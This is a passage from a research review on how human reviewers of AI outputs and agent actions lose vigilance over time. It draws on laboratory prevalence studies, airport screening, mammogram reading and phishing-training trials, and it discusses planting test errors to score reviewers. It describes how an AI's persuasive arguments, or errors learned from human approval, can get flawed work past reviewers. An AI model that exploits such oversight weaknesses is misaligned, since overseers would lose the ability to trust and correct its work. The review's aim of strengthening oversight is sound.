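Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people a series of dots that ranged from very purple to very blue and asked whether each one was blue. When the researchers reduced dots from the blue half of the range from 50% of the series to 6%, participants began to call some purple dots blue. They did so even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer, or told them to be consistent and paid them for it. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed.

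In one of the seven studies, the task closely resembled a reviewer's work. Eighty-four students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. For half of the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. These students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one to give participants a plant as a remedy for itching when it causes itching. Students who saw a steady share of unethical proposals did not change.

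Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback likely explains why rarity makes people stricter in some experiments and more lenient in others. They repeated the dot task with and without feedback on each answer, and reduced the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. People called fewer dots blue when they got feedback, as in the low-prevalence effect, and more when they didn't. Sensitivity barely changed in either case.

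Lyu and colleagues explain this by what people can keep track of. People without feedback notice only that they are answering "blue" less often, so they may suspect that they have become too strict about what counts as blue, and compensate. People with feedback learn that most of their errors are now false alarms, simply because there are many more chances to make one, and become more cautious about saying "blue". Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found the same contrast in visual search. When targets were rare, people who got feedback missed more of them, while people without it raised more false alarms and didn't reliably miss more.

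Feedback isn't the whole explanation. Fleck and Mitroff gave participants no feedback, yet the miss rate among those who couldn't correct their answers was about three times as high when tools were rare. But they told participants before each set of images whether targets would be frequent or rare, and people who know that targets are rare have less reason to think they are overlooking them. In another study, cited by Lyu and colleagues, fingerprint examiners showed the low-prevalence effect with feedback and neither effect without it.

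People who approve agents' actions will probably become more lenient over time, because they know that nearly all requests are harmless and, like code reviewers, they hear mostly about what they wrongly rejected. Raters who judge whether answers are rude, biased or harmful may well become stricter, because they seldom learn whether they were right and the categories have no clear boundaries. As the model improves, they could start to mark down answers they would have passed a year earlier. A developer who relied on their ratings would then underestimate how much the model had improved.

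A stricter rater isn't necessarily safer. In the experiments by Levari and colleagues, the extra rejections fell on borderline cases, so a rater could become fussier about tone and still miss a confidently stated factual error. These changes also occurred within one sitting, as the share of targets fell sharply. People might respond differently to a slow decline over months.

### Finding an object and judging an argument

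Flaws in AI outputs can be harder to recognise than a target such as a wrench, which people usually identify when they look straight at it. In the coding experiment, some participants failed to recognise a defect even after their own checks had exposed it. Experimenters who studied rare targets also placed them without regard to where people tend to look, whereas a model trained on human approval may learn to produce errors that people don't find, like the faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators wrote.

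In a visual search, extra time lets people look at more of the image. But a reviewer who spends longer on an AI's output may spend that time reading the AI's argument for it. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers for 20 minutes each became more confident even in the wrong ones. Slowing reviewers down is therefore more promising if they use the time to run the code or check a source.

A second reviewer may also help less against persuasion than against missed targets in visual search. *Errors in visual search* found that when targets are clearly visible, people miss them almost entirely at random. If each look misses 30% of targets at random, two independent looks miss 9%. But an argument that persuades one reviewer may persuade the next for the same reason, so a second reviewer would add more protection if they judged the output before seeing the argument.

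Rarity could make persuasion more or less effective, depending on why reviewers miss rare flaws. Suppose reviewers miss 7% of flaws when flaws are common and 30% when they are rare, like Wolfe's participants. Suppose also that an AI's argument makes each flawed output look sounder by half a standard deviation of the evidence. Under signal detection theory, the argument raises misses from 7% to about 16% when flaws are common, a persuasion gap of 9 points. If rarity only shifts reviewers' criterion for reporting a flaw, the argument raises misses from 30% to 49% when flaws are rare, a gap of 19 points. If reviewers instead skip about a quarter of the outputs and their arguments, and judge the rest as they do when flaws are common, the gap shrinks to 7 points.

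## Field evidence from airport screening and mammogram reading

Airport security officers and the specialists who read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) look for rare targets for a living, often for years. Studies of their work can show whether the declines psychologists find in the laboratory also occur when a miss could lead to a death. These studies can't show how reviewers respond to persuasion, because nobody tries to persuade these workers to clear a bag or a mammogram.

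### Planting threats in real bags

Bombs and guns turn up so rarely at checkpoints that an airport can't tell from ordinary work how well its screeners would detect one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which plants fictional threats among real passengers' bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure.

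The system inserts a recorded X-ray image of a threat from a library at a random position in the images of between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the screen immediately shows whether the system had planted one. If so, the screener examines the image again with the planted threat removed, because the bag may also contain a real one. If not, staff search the bag or test it for explosives. The system records every planted threat as a hit or a miss, and airports often add up the results every six months.

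EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate is below a threshold. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) add that at many airports these screeners must pass an X-ray image test before returning to work.

The planted threats raise the base rate from almost nothing to a few per cent, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. They also give screeners feedback that real work can't supply, because the airport knows which threats it planted. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study in which security professionals missed rare fake IDs, points out that if someone already knew the right answer in real work, nobody would need the screener.

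*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a 2026 meta-analysis, confirms that when targets are rare, feedback after every item is associated with greater leniency. Most of that feedback concerns items without a target. Threat image projection adds feedback about threats, so it should do less to make people lenient.

Wolfe, Brunelli, Rubinstein and Horowitz tested a similar idea in 2013 on 125 newly trained US airport officers, as part of the officers' final evaluation. The officers searched simulated bags in five blocks. In the first three, at most 5% of bags contained a threat and the officers got no feedback. In the fourth, half of the bags contained a threat and the officers got full feedback. In the fifth, threats were rare again.

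The officers missed a larger share of threats when threats were rare, so their training had not protected them from the low-prevalence effect. They did better and were more willing to report a threat in the last block than in the first three, so the burst of frequent threats seems to have helped. But the burst always came fourth, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The last block also came right after the burst, so we can't tell whether the benefit would have lasted until the next day's shift.

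### What a screener's score measures

Buser and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. To find out whether scores on these threats reflect the detection of real items, they compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of detecting the item in a covert test.

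Screeners caught 79% of the real items in the covert tests, though, which was a smaller share than they caught of the planted ones. Scores on planted items still help to identify who is likely to catch more real threats, but a score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would catch 90% of them.

The average score rose over the four years. Such long records are rare, and this one shows no sign that screeners became less watchful. But Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats or had just learned to recognise the planted images. The airport had two libraries, each with about 1,000 images showing some 250 objects from four angles, and it replaced at least 10% of the images each year. The average screener saw 345 planted images per half-year. If the two libraries held different objects, someone who stayed for all four years would have seen each object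 four or five times.

The system also recorded no usable false alarm rate, so the researchers couldn't calculate d′ or c. A screener who rejected every bag would have scored 100%. Some other systems show complete recorded images of bags, including harmless ones, so they can measure false alarms as well as hits.

Scoring a screener reliably takes many planted threats. In the first half-year, 93 per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. By the eighth half-year, most screeners scored so highly that they were hard to tell apart, and the same reliability required 189. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 required 214 planted threats on average.

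### Threats outside the library

Scores can't measure how well a screener would detect kinds of threats that aren't in the library. The phone-game data from Mitroff and Biggs suggest that a screener who sees a planted gun every week may still miss an unfamiliar device.

Screeners may also learn to spot signs that an image was planted instead of the threat it shows. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images. After a correction for how the team had chosen the images, 24% showed visible faults in the insertion, such as an object that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. In 26% the scene was unrealistic, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. About a third of the images had at least one of these problems. These problems were much more common when the system had projected the threat onto loose items in a tray (65%) than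 onto a bag (8%).

An employer who plants errors in an AI's work could easily make the same mistake. If a person writes the errors and the model writes everything else, reviewers may notice the change in style.

Screeners may also come to think that only the system produces threats. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it planted nothing in it. Frequent covert tests remind them that a passenger might really be carrying a weapon.

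Screeners can prepare for unpredictable threats by learning what harmless items look like, so that anything else stands out. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* reports four experiments in which novices learned 14 categories of permitted items and then searched simulated bags effectively. Similar training might suit people who approve an agent's commands, since most commands fall into a few familiar kinds. It would help less against errors that look just like sound work.

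### The 20-minute limit and recurrent training

European rules let screeners view X-ray images for 20 minutes at a time, then require a ten-minute break or a different task. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) report that an airport security expert told them the limit was probably based on vigilance experiments like Mackworth's. They say it did not come from research on X-ray inspection.

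Later research gives little support for the 20-minute figure. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had screeners inspect simulated bags for an hour, either continuously or with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. The study found no decline in performance in either group. The breaks didn't improve detection, though screeners who worked without them reported more distress.

Meuter and Lacherez (2016) measured how often screeners at a working airport detected planted threats over periods of up to 30 minutes. According to Buser and colleagues' summary, the hit rate stayed steady when bags came slowly, but when screeners examined more than 5.4 bags a minute, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. The share of threats they missed therefore roughly doubled, from 6% to 13%.

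In a four-month study at an international airport, Buser and colleagues randomly assigned screeners to sessions of about 20 minutes or up to 60 minutes, and analysed the 41 who completed at least eight sessions. The two groups detected almost the same share of planted threats (85.7% with short sessions and 85.5% with long ones). During long sessions, the hit rate fell only when bags came quickly, which was true of about 15% of images. Regardless of how quickly bags came, screeners worked slightly faster and sent slightly fewer bags for a manual search as the session went on.

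The study by Buser and colleagues provides only limited evidence for hour-long sessions. Screeners in the long-session group could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged only 35 minutes. They also worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues suggest extending the session limit to 30 or 40 minutes, which fits the evidence better than 60 would. The screeners considered about 32 minutes ideal.

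Over the four months, the hit rate rose in the long-session group and didn't clearly change in the other group. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest decline in the second group, but nothing suggests that either group became steadily less watchful. Differences between individuals explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rates as time on task, workload, date and time of day combined. An employer might therefore gain more from choosing and training reviewers well than from adjusting the length of their sessions.

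Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998 also requires screeners who train in a classroom or on a computer to complete at least six hours of image-recognition training and testing in every six-month period. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies in which screeners needed initial and recurrent computer-based training to reach and maintain high detection. Those findings support regular practice but don't establish that six hours is the right amount. The four-year airport record can't establish that either, because training, experience, staff selection and familiar images could all have raised the scores.

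### Reading more than a million mammograms

Breast screening let researchers look for a vigilance decrement on a much larger scale. In England, two specialists read each woman's mammograms, and they normally go through a batch in the same order, so if their attention fades, it fades on the same women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether reversing the order for one reader would help, since each reader would then be fresh for the cases the other read last.

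A mammogram trial covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers at 46 screening centres. Software randomly assigned the two readers of each batch to read it in the same order or in opposite orders. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of the women whose batches were read in opposite orders and 0.87% of those whose batches were read in the same order. Readers using opposite orders also disagreed no more often, though they should have if a fresh reader had been catching what a tired one missed.

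The researchers had hoped to find one extra cancer for every 2,000 women, an increase of 0.05 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from a decrease of 0.02 points to an increase of 0.04, so a benefit that large is unlikely.

But most batches were probably too short for vigilance to decline seriously. A typical batch of 35 women would take about 20 minutes to read at the median pace of 36 seconds per woman. In 30 of the 46 centres, the second reader could also look up the first reader's decision, which may have hidden some differences between the two readers.

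In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) joined batches that a reader had completed without a break of 20 minutes or more, because readers often went through several in a row. This let them examine sessions of up to 200 women, which took most readers over two hours. They analysed only first readers' decisions and, to count misses, included cancers diagnosed up to three years later. In the table, "recalled" means that the reader wanted the woman to return for further tests.

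| Position since the last break | Women recalled | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th woman | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th woman | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

As readers worked through a batch, they became faster and raised fewer false alarms, while the share of cancers they found showed no clear change. The same pattern appeared when readers took the batch in reverse, so it wasn't because the mammograms at the end were easier to judge.

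Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that readers had no significant vigilance decrement and became more accurate overall. The reduction in false alarms is very clear, but the data are also consistent with a small decline in detection. In their model, the odds of finding a cancer fell by 0.2% for every five additional women (95% confidence interval from a 0.6% fall to a 0.08% rise). Over 200 women, that compounds to a fall of about 8% (interval from about a 21% fall to about a 3% rise).

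Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that in a study of Norwegian mammograms from 610,104 women, detection fell by about 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 women a reader assessed after a break. In the English model, detection falls by about 4% over the same number of women. The two studies may therefore have found a similar effect on detection, although only the Norwegian result was statistically significant.

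Both sets of results are consistent with a rising criterion. As a session continues, readers spend less time on each image and want stronger evidence before they recall a woman, like Ana in the earlier example. They miss few additional cancers this way if they start out so cautious that nearly all the borderline cases they later let go are harmless. A reviewer who already approves 97% of what an agent proposes may have less room to become more lenient without letting serious flaws through.

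Breaks made readers stricter again. At the start of a session, they recalled about 5% of women after at least eight hours away, and 4.7% when the analysis also included breaks as short as 20 minutes. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) had found a similar pattern in four years of records from seven readers, who recalled more of the first ten women after a break than of the next ten. Breaks might therefore lead people reviewing AI outputs to reject more of them without getting better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones.

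### Why professionals hold up better than laboratory participants

Unlike the signals in Mackworth's test, a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides, and the reader can take a break when they need one. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think these differences help explain the better results, along with the readers' expertise and their motivation to prevent illness, which participants in an experiment don't have.

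Employers also select and monitor these professionals far more closely than most companies monitor people who review AI outputs. English breast screening readers must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year and take an annual test. Each month, their centres review cancers found between screenings, so readers can learn about some of their misses, though late. Airports retrain screeners with low scores. The results show that watchfulness can last under this kind of supervision, but they are poor evidence about a reviewer who approves an agent's actions alone for six months and never takes a test.

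The second mammogram reader is also part of this protection. *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time*, a summary from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research, limits the trial's findings to programmes where two people read each case.

Reviewers can also perform steadily but poorly, so checking whether they get worse during a shift won't reveal how much they were missing at the start of it. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite an undercover operation in which airport screeners missed more than 70% of mock weapons and explosives. In their own data, screening missed 2,046 of the 10,807 cancers that doctors diagnosed at screening or in the next three years, although some of those cancers had probably grown since the mammogram.

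### What employers of AI reviewers could copy

The airport method transfers most easily to jobs with many quick decisions. At a planting rate of 3%, a reviewer has to check more than 3,300 items to encounter 100 planted errors. A person who approves an agent's commands might get through that many in a few weeks. A code reviewer who checks 100 changes a month would take almost three years, so it makes more sense to measure code reviewers as a team.

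An employer should also include outputs that experts have confirmed are sound, to measure false alarms. Otherwise a reviewer could improve their score just by rejecting more. Testers could occasionally try to get a harmful change through the whole process, as covert testers do at airports, which would also test the automated checks and the second reviewer. When a real flaw is found months later, a manager can show it to the person who approved the output, as breast screening centres do with missed cancers.

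Planted errors probably shouldn't replace a second reviewer. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding cases with known answers did not improve sensitivity beyond what double screening achieved. The airport studies suggest that employers should limit how quickly work arrives before they limit session length, since detection fell mainly when screeners were busy.

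The library of test images is the hardest part to copy. A gun looks much the same from one year to the next, so an airport can use most of its images for several years. AI models change every few months, and their errors change with them. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the errors in a library collected from an old model, but 60% of a new model's errors are of unfamiliar kinds. If reviewers catch half of those and still catch 90% of the familiar kinds, they catch 66% of the new model's errors overall. Their score on the library is still 90%, or higher if they have started to recognise the items.

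The explanations also go out of date. If the new model's explanations are more persuasive than the old model's, a library of old outputs with their original explanations will understate the persuasion gap. An employer would have to keep adding flawed outputs from the current model, along with the model's explanations defending them.

Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%. Doing the same in a test of AI reviewers would keep it informative but also make it harder, so scores may fall even if the reviewers haven't changed. Recent hires should therefore take the same test for comparison.

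## Phishing trials and how often training must be repeated

A phishing email is written to persuade its reader, unlike a bag or a mammogram. The sender poses as someone the reader trusts, such as an employer or a bank, and gives a reason to click a link, open a file or type in a password. Many employers train their staff to resist these emails, so researchers have been able to test the training on thousands of people over many months.

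In a simulated phishing campaign, an employer sends its staff harmless imitations of phishing emails, called lures, and records who clicks. In embedded training, anyone who clicks lands on a page that explains the trick and how to spot it next time. The idea is that people learn best right after a mistake. However, people who don't click get no lesson.

### A trial with 19,789 hospital employees

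*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large US healthcare organisation. The organisation randomly assigned employees to five groups, and each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months, drawn from a set of ten. In four groups, employees who clicked got a lesson, which was either a static page or an interactive exercise and gave either general advice or advice tailored to the email. In the fifth group, the untrained control, they saw only a "page not found" error.

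Training reduced the average click rate across the ten lures by 1.7 percentage points, with the control group at 13.8% and the trained groups at 12.0%. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the benefit is small. By the end, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

The average understates a lesson's effect on the people who saw one, because most employees in the trained groups had not yet seen a lesson when a typical lure arrived. About 10% of employees clicked in the first month and 56% had clicked by the eighth, so in an average month perhaps 30% of the trained groups had seen a lesson. If those people account for the whole difference between the trained and control groups, the lesson lowered their click rate by roughly five or six percentage points. Some of that drop may come from learning that they had fallen for a test, which nobody told the control group.

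The choice of lure mattered far more than the training. A notice about a suspended Outlook account drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. An employer that sent the vacation lure in January and the Outlook lure in June would see clicks fall by 94%, and could credit its training even if nobody had learned anything. Tests that seed errors in AI outputs carry the same risk if some errors are easier to catch than others. An untrained comparison group would show whether reviewers had improved because of the training.

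Employees also had to take a general security course every year, on dates that varied from person to person. If the course helped and its effects faded, people who had just taken it should have clicked less than people who took it ten months earlier. Ho and colleagues found no such pattern. The odds of clicking fell by only 0.2% for every 30 days since the course. A permanent benefit would also produce no pattern, but earlier studies found that security knowledge fades within months, which makes a permanent benefit unlikely.

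### Whether the lessons or the people made the difference

Employees spent no more than ten seconds on over half of the embedded lessons and less than a minute on more than 75%, and they completed only 24%. They completed later lessons about as often as their first, so growing tired of the lessons doesn't seem to explain the low completion rate.

Employees who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later lure than employees who were offered interactive lessons but never finished one. The lesson may have taught them something, or people who finish lessons may also read their email more carefully. Ho and colleagues see some evidence that the lesson itself helped, because finishing a static lesson brought no such benefit. If conscientiousness explained everything, employees who finished static lessons should also have clicked less.

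This argument is weaker than it looks, because finishing an interactive lesson is a stricter test of conscientiousness than finishing a static one. Employees had to answer every question to complete an interactive lesson, but only had to click a button at the bottom of the page to complete a static one. Comparing the randomly assigned groups doesn't settle the matter either. The two groups clicked on phishing links about equally often overall, but so few people finished interactive lessons that even a real 19% benefit would have lowered the interactive group's average click rate by only a few tenths of a point. Ho and colleagues rightly leave the question open.

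In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of a click and the lesson that followed it from lasting differences between people. They analysed the records of 19,341 university staff over 17 phishing campaigns. Staff who clicked on one lure clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for staff who hadn't clicked. After adjusting for each person's history and stable traits, the researchers estimated that a click and its lesson raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. They conclude that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between people, which fits the lower estimate better.

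Every click in that study led to a lesson, so the study can't show what would have happened without lessons. It did find more repeat clicking when successive lures used similar persuasive cues. Reviewers may also be prone to repeat mistakes if a model's arguments for its outputs tend to be similar each time. Lessons that appealed to emotion or explained how to report an email seemed to prevent repeat clicking. However, each lure had its own lesson, and 17 pairs of lures and lessons are too few to separate the effect of the lesson from that of the lure.

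### Trials at other employers

The longest of these randomised trials found that embedded training did slight harm. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent each of them eight lures. Half of the employees saw a lesson page after falling for a lure. That half clicked on about 6.1% of lures (3,593 clicks), compared with about 5.2% (3,087 clicks) for the other half. They also took dangerous actions, such as entering a password, more often (2,730 times versus 2,155).

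The lesson page may have reassured people. In a survey afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. But only 151 of the 1,000 employees invited completed the survey, so this explanation is little more than a plausible guess. The trial also tested only voluntary lessons, not compulsory ones.

Warnings on the emails worked much better. The company showed a third of the employees a short warning above each lure, another third a detailed one, and the rest none. The group with no warning clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 for the short-warning group and 1,289 for the detailed-warning group. But the company put these warnings only on its own lures, so there were no false alarms. Real filters also flag harmless emails, and people would probably start ignoring warnings that are often wrong.

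In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) tested training that employees had to complete before any phishing lure arrived. At a US financial technology firm, 6,023 people watched videos and took a quiz, 6,026 watched the videos and did interactive exercises, and 462 got no training until after the study. Each received one lure within three months of the training. Trained employees clicked 10.5% of the time and untrained ones 9.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Training also did not clearly increase the share who reported the lure.

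The title is too strong for these data because the control group was small. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of training runs from a 2.1-point decrease in clicks to a 3.5-point increase. That range includes the 1.7-point benefit at the San Diego hospitals, so the two trials don't contradict each other.

Rozema and Davis also graded their lures with the Phish Scale, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The scale rates how many visible faults an email has, such as spelling mistakes or an odd address, and how well its story fits the recipient's work. Employees clicked on 7.0% of easy lures, 8.7% of medium ones and 15.0% of hard ones. Training seemed to work better against hard lures than easy ones, by more than nine points. This would be good news for reviewers who face subtle errors, but the comparison relies on even fewer untrained people at each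 level, and Rozema and Davis treat it cautiously.

*Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention* (Yeng, 2026) describes a trial at a Norwegian hospital that tested a brief message instead of a lesson. Some staff answered a questionnaire with an added message, designed to make them uncomfortable about acting against what they knew of phishing, and others answered it without the message. When a phishing lure followed, 44% of the 32 people who had seen the message clicked, compared with 65% of the 34 who had not. The groups were so small that the true effect could lie anywhere from slight harm to a reduction of about 45 percentage points. The trial also used only one lure, so it can't show whether such a message would keep working if repeated.

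### Employees as an alarm system

Lain and colleagues found more encouraging results for employees as a group. The company added a button for reporting suspicious emails, and employees used it at a steady rate for 15 months. Individual employees reported only about 9% of the lures, but about a tenth of the reports came within five minutes of the email and at least 30% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attack reached 100 people, between 8 and 25 would report it. About 68% of reports were correct, and an automated second check left the company's specialists with about 1.5 emails a day to handle.

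This is some of the best evidence that watchfulness can last more than a year without constant retraining. It applies to the workforce as a whole rather than to each person, because new reporters could have replaced people who lost interest. Most reporters sent in six emails or fewer over the whole period, far less work than reviewing AI outputs all day.

Employees who heard that they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more. This fits the earlier experiments on feedback, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the group without such feedback included people who had only ever reported harmless emails. Those people may have been less able or less interested from the start.

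Reports protect only people who haven't yet acted. In the trial by Rozema and Davis, 17 lures were both reported and clicked, and just over half of these were reported before anyone clicked. A person who approves a single agent's command usually has no colleague looking at the same command who could warn them. Reporting suits faults that recur across many users, such as a model that keeps inventing sources, where it could work even if each user has only a small chance of noticing the fault.

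### How long the benefit of training lasts

The large trials can't show how often training must be repeated, because none of them found much benefit in the first place, so there was little to fade. The best evidence on timing comes from tests of whether people can recognise phishing when asked to look for it.

Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, studied a German land survey office where all staff had to attend a security tutorial of three to four hours. Volunteers then judged screenshots of 20 emails, half of them phishing. Different employees took the test at each stage, and the researchers analysed results from 409 people in all. Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues (2022), in *Phishing awareness and education*, adapted the material into an online course of nearly two hours, in which students had to pass exercises to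 continue. The researchers tested the same 16 students three times.

| Time of test | Sensitivity (d′), office staff | Sensitivity (d′), students |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.11 | 1.28 |
| Straight after | 2.13 | 2.66 |
| Four months later | 1.60 | not tested |
| Five months later | not tested | 2.47 |
| Six months later | no reliable gain | not tested |
| Eight months later | no reliable gain | not tested |

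The tutorial improved sensitivity without a clear change in the criterion. The results in the table are consistent with a gradual decline, so they don't show that the benefit suddenly disappears between four and six months. The office staff had lost about half of their gain by four months. If the gain kept halving every four months, it would fall from the original 1.02 to about 0.35 at six months and 0.25 at eight. Both are below the gain of about 0.4 needed to count as reliable with groups this small.

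The students kept much more of their gain, perhaps because they had to pass the exercises. But not all of the 46 students who started the study finished it, and those who did may have been the most motivated. They also saw the same screenshots each time. Berens (2024), in *When Awareness Fades and There Is No Support*, reports that even a five-minute video had a measurable benefit after eight weeks, though with only 22 people.

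Some skills lasted longer than others. Before the course, the students caught 66% of phishing emails with a web address unrelated to the supposed sender, and they caught all of them both straight afterwards and five months later. For addresses with a small alteration, such as a typo in a company's name, the catch rate rose from 46% to 71% and then fell to 42%. People seem to remember a simple rule, such as where to look, better than they keep up close inspection. Code reviewers might similarly remember to check which files an agent changed but stop noticing a wrong variable name.

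The students also became slightly more lenient between the second and third tests. They missed 10% of phishing emails straight after the course and 15% five months later, while their false alarm rate fell from 9% to 6%. Berens and colleagues describe this as a return towards overcaution, but they seem to have misread the sign of the criterion. With 16 students, the shift may be due to chance. If it is real, it resembles Ana's record in the earlier example, and measuring sensitivity alone would not have revealed most of it.

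### What a booster has to contain

Once the tutorial's benefit was no longer detectable, Reinheimer and colleagues tried four boosters: a full text, a video, a pair of interactive example emails and a shortened text. Immediately afterwards, d′ was 1.80 with the video, 1.73 with the interactive examples and 1.61 with the full text. The shortened text, which took about three minutes, didn't produce a reliable gain. A booster can therefore be much shorter than the original training, though the shortened text was apparently too short.

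Interactive examples and the full text also made staff more inclined to call an email phishing, but the video didn't clearly do so. Which is better depends on how much harm misses and false alarms do.

Six months after the boosters, people who had watched the video scored 1.77 and those who had used the interactive examples scored 1.96. Reinheimer and colleagues recommend these two formats, but people given the full text scored 1.93, so the case against the text is unconvincing. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the text's benefit lasted. The follow-up groups were tiny. Only 12 of the 43 people who had used the interactive examples could be matched to their later results, and those 12 scored higher than the whole group had straight after the booster, probably because the more capable or motivated people came back.

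These studies support repeating phishing training every four to six months, with a booster of several minutes rather than another full tutorial. They don't support waiting a year. The interval also depends on how much skill an employer will accept losing. If the tutorial's gain halves every four months, keeping at least three quarters of it would require a booster about every seven weeks. None of the trials randomly varied how often people received simulated phishing emails, so they can't show whether more frequent tests would keep staff alert between sessions.

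A change of model could make AI reviewers' training out of date before they forget it. Resistance to persuasive arguments may also fade at a different rate from the effects of phishing training, and researchers have tested it and its boosters separately.

### Whether poor delivery explains the failures

Defenders of training can fairly reply that the hospital trial tested lessons most people never read. Trained employees received an average of about one lesson in eight months and usually closed it within seconds. In the German office, where attendance was compulsory and an instructor discussed examples with the group, people became clearly better at recognising phishing.

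But better delivery hasn't reliably reduced clicks at work. The financial firm's employees all completed their training, half of them with interactive exercises, but still clicked about as often as untrained colleagues. According to Ho and colleagues, a later trial by Lain's team, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that lessons were no more effective when they were compulsory or came with incentives. Lessons in that trial reduced clicks slightly, but no more than emails that only warned of consequences for failing future tests. The benefit may have come from being reminded that phishing exists rather than from the lessons' content.

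Much of the conflict probably arises because the tests put people in different situations. The German staff knew they were looking for phishing and had no other task. Employees who open a phishing email at work are trying to get through their inbox, and knowing how to inspect a link doesn't help if they never think to do it. Training seems able to teach people to spot phishing, but it has at best a small effect on whether they use that skill when they're busy.

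### How a click differs from an approval

A phishing lure and an AI's case for a flawed output both reach people during routine work and give them a reason to accept something harmful. The lure is always deliberate deception, whereas the AI may be deceiving the reviewer or may be wrong. Reviewers have an advantage over employees because looking for faults is their job. This makes the German test a closer match to AI review than the inbox trials, at least early in a deployment. Even so, staff looking only for phishing missed 38% of it before the tutorial and 20% right after. An approver who now sees permission prompts as interruptions may be closer to an employee clearing an inbox.

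Click rates can't be used to estimate a reviewer's miss rate, because an employee can avoid failing by ignoring the email. In the university study by Hydari and colleagues, staff opened only about 35% of the lures in campaigns that tracked opening, and they reported 5.6% of lures across all campaigns. Most people who didn't click therefore gave no sign of having detected anything. A reviewer has to make a decision, and will sometimes approve a bad output where an employee would have left the email unread.

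AI outputs probably also resemble the hard lures more than the easy ones. They rarely contain spelling mistakes, and their subject fits the reviewer's work because the reviewer or a colleague asked for them. Rozema and Davis doubt that the Phish Scale will remain useful for lures written by AI, for much the same reason. These trials can't be used to measure a persuasion gap because none of them sent the same request with and without a persuasive story. The spread from 1.8% to 30.8% shows that the message matters a great deal, but those lures differed in topic as well as persuasiveness.

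Reviewers could get far more practice than the hospital employees did. Suppose an employer plants 30 errors a month in the outputs a reviewer checks and explains each one the reviewer misses. A reviewer who missed 40% of them would get 12 lessons a month, or 96 in the time that an average hospital employee got one. The phishing trials don't show whether that much practice would work, or whether reviewers would start closing the explanations within seconds too.

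## Studies of content moderators exposed to false claims

Content moderators review online posts and remove those that break a platform's rules. Because their job is to judge what they read, they resemble reviewers of AI outputs more closely than employees clearing an inbox do. Spence and DeMarco (2025) report in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* that moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds for a decision and may make thousands in a shift. Moderators also see the same false claims repeatedly, which could gradually make the claims seem true.

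In a 2019 report in The Verge, some former moderators told the journalist Casey Newton that the posts they reviewed had slowly led them to question parts of the Holocaust or to doubt that terrorists carried out the 9/11 attacks. Such accounts can't show how common the problem is, or whether these people would have developed these doubts anyway.

### Why repeated claims seem truer

People tend to judge a claim as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* credits the first demonstration to Hasher and colleagues, who had people rate trivia statements over several sessions. People rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, whether or not the statements were true.

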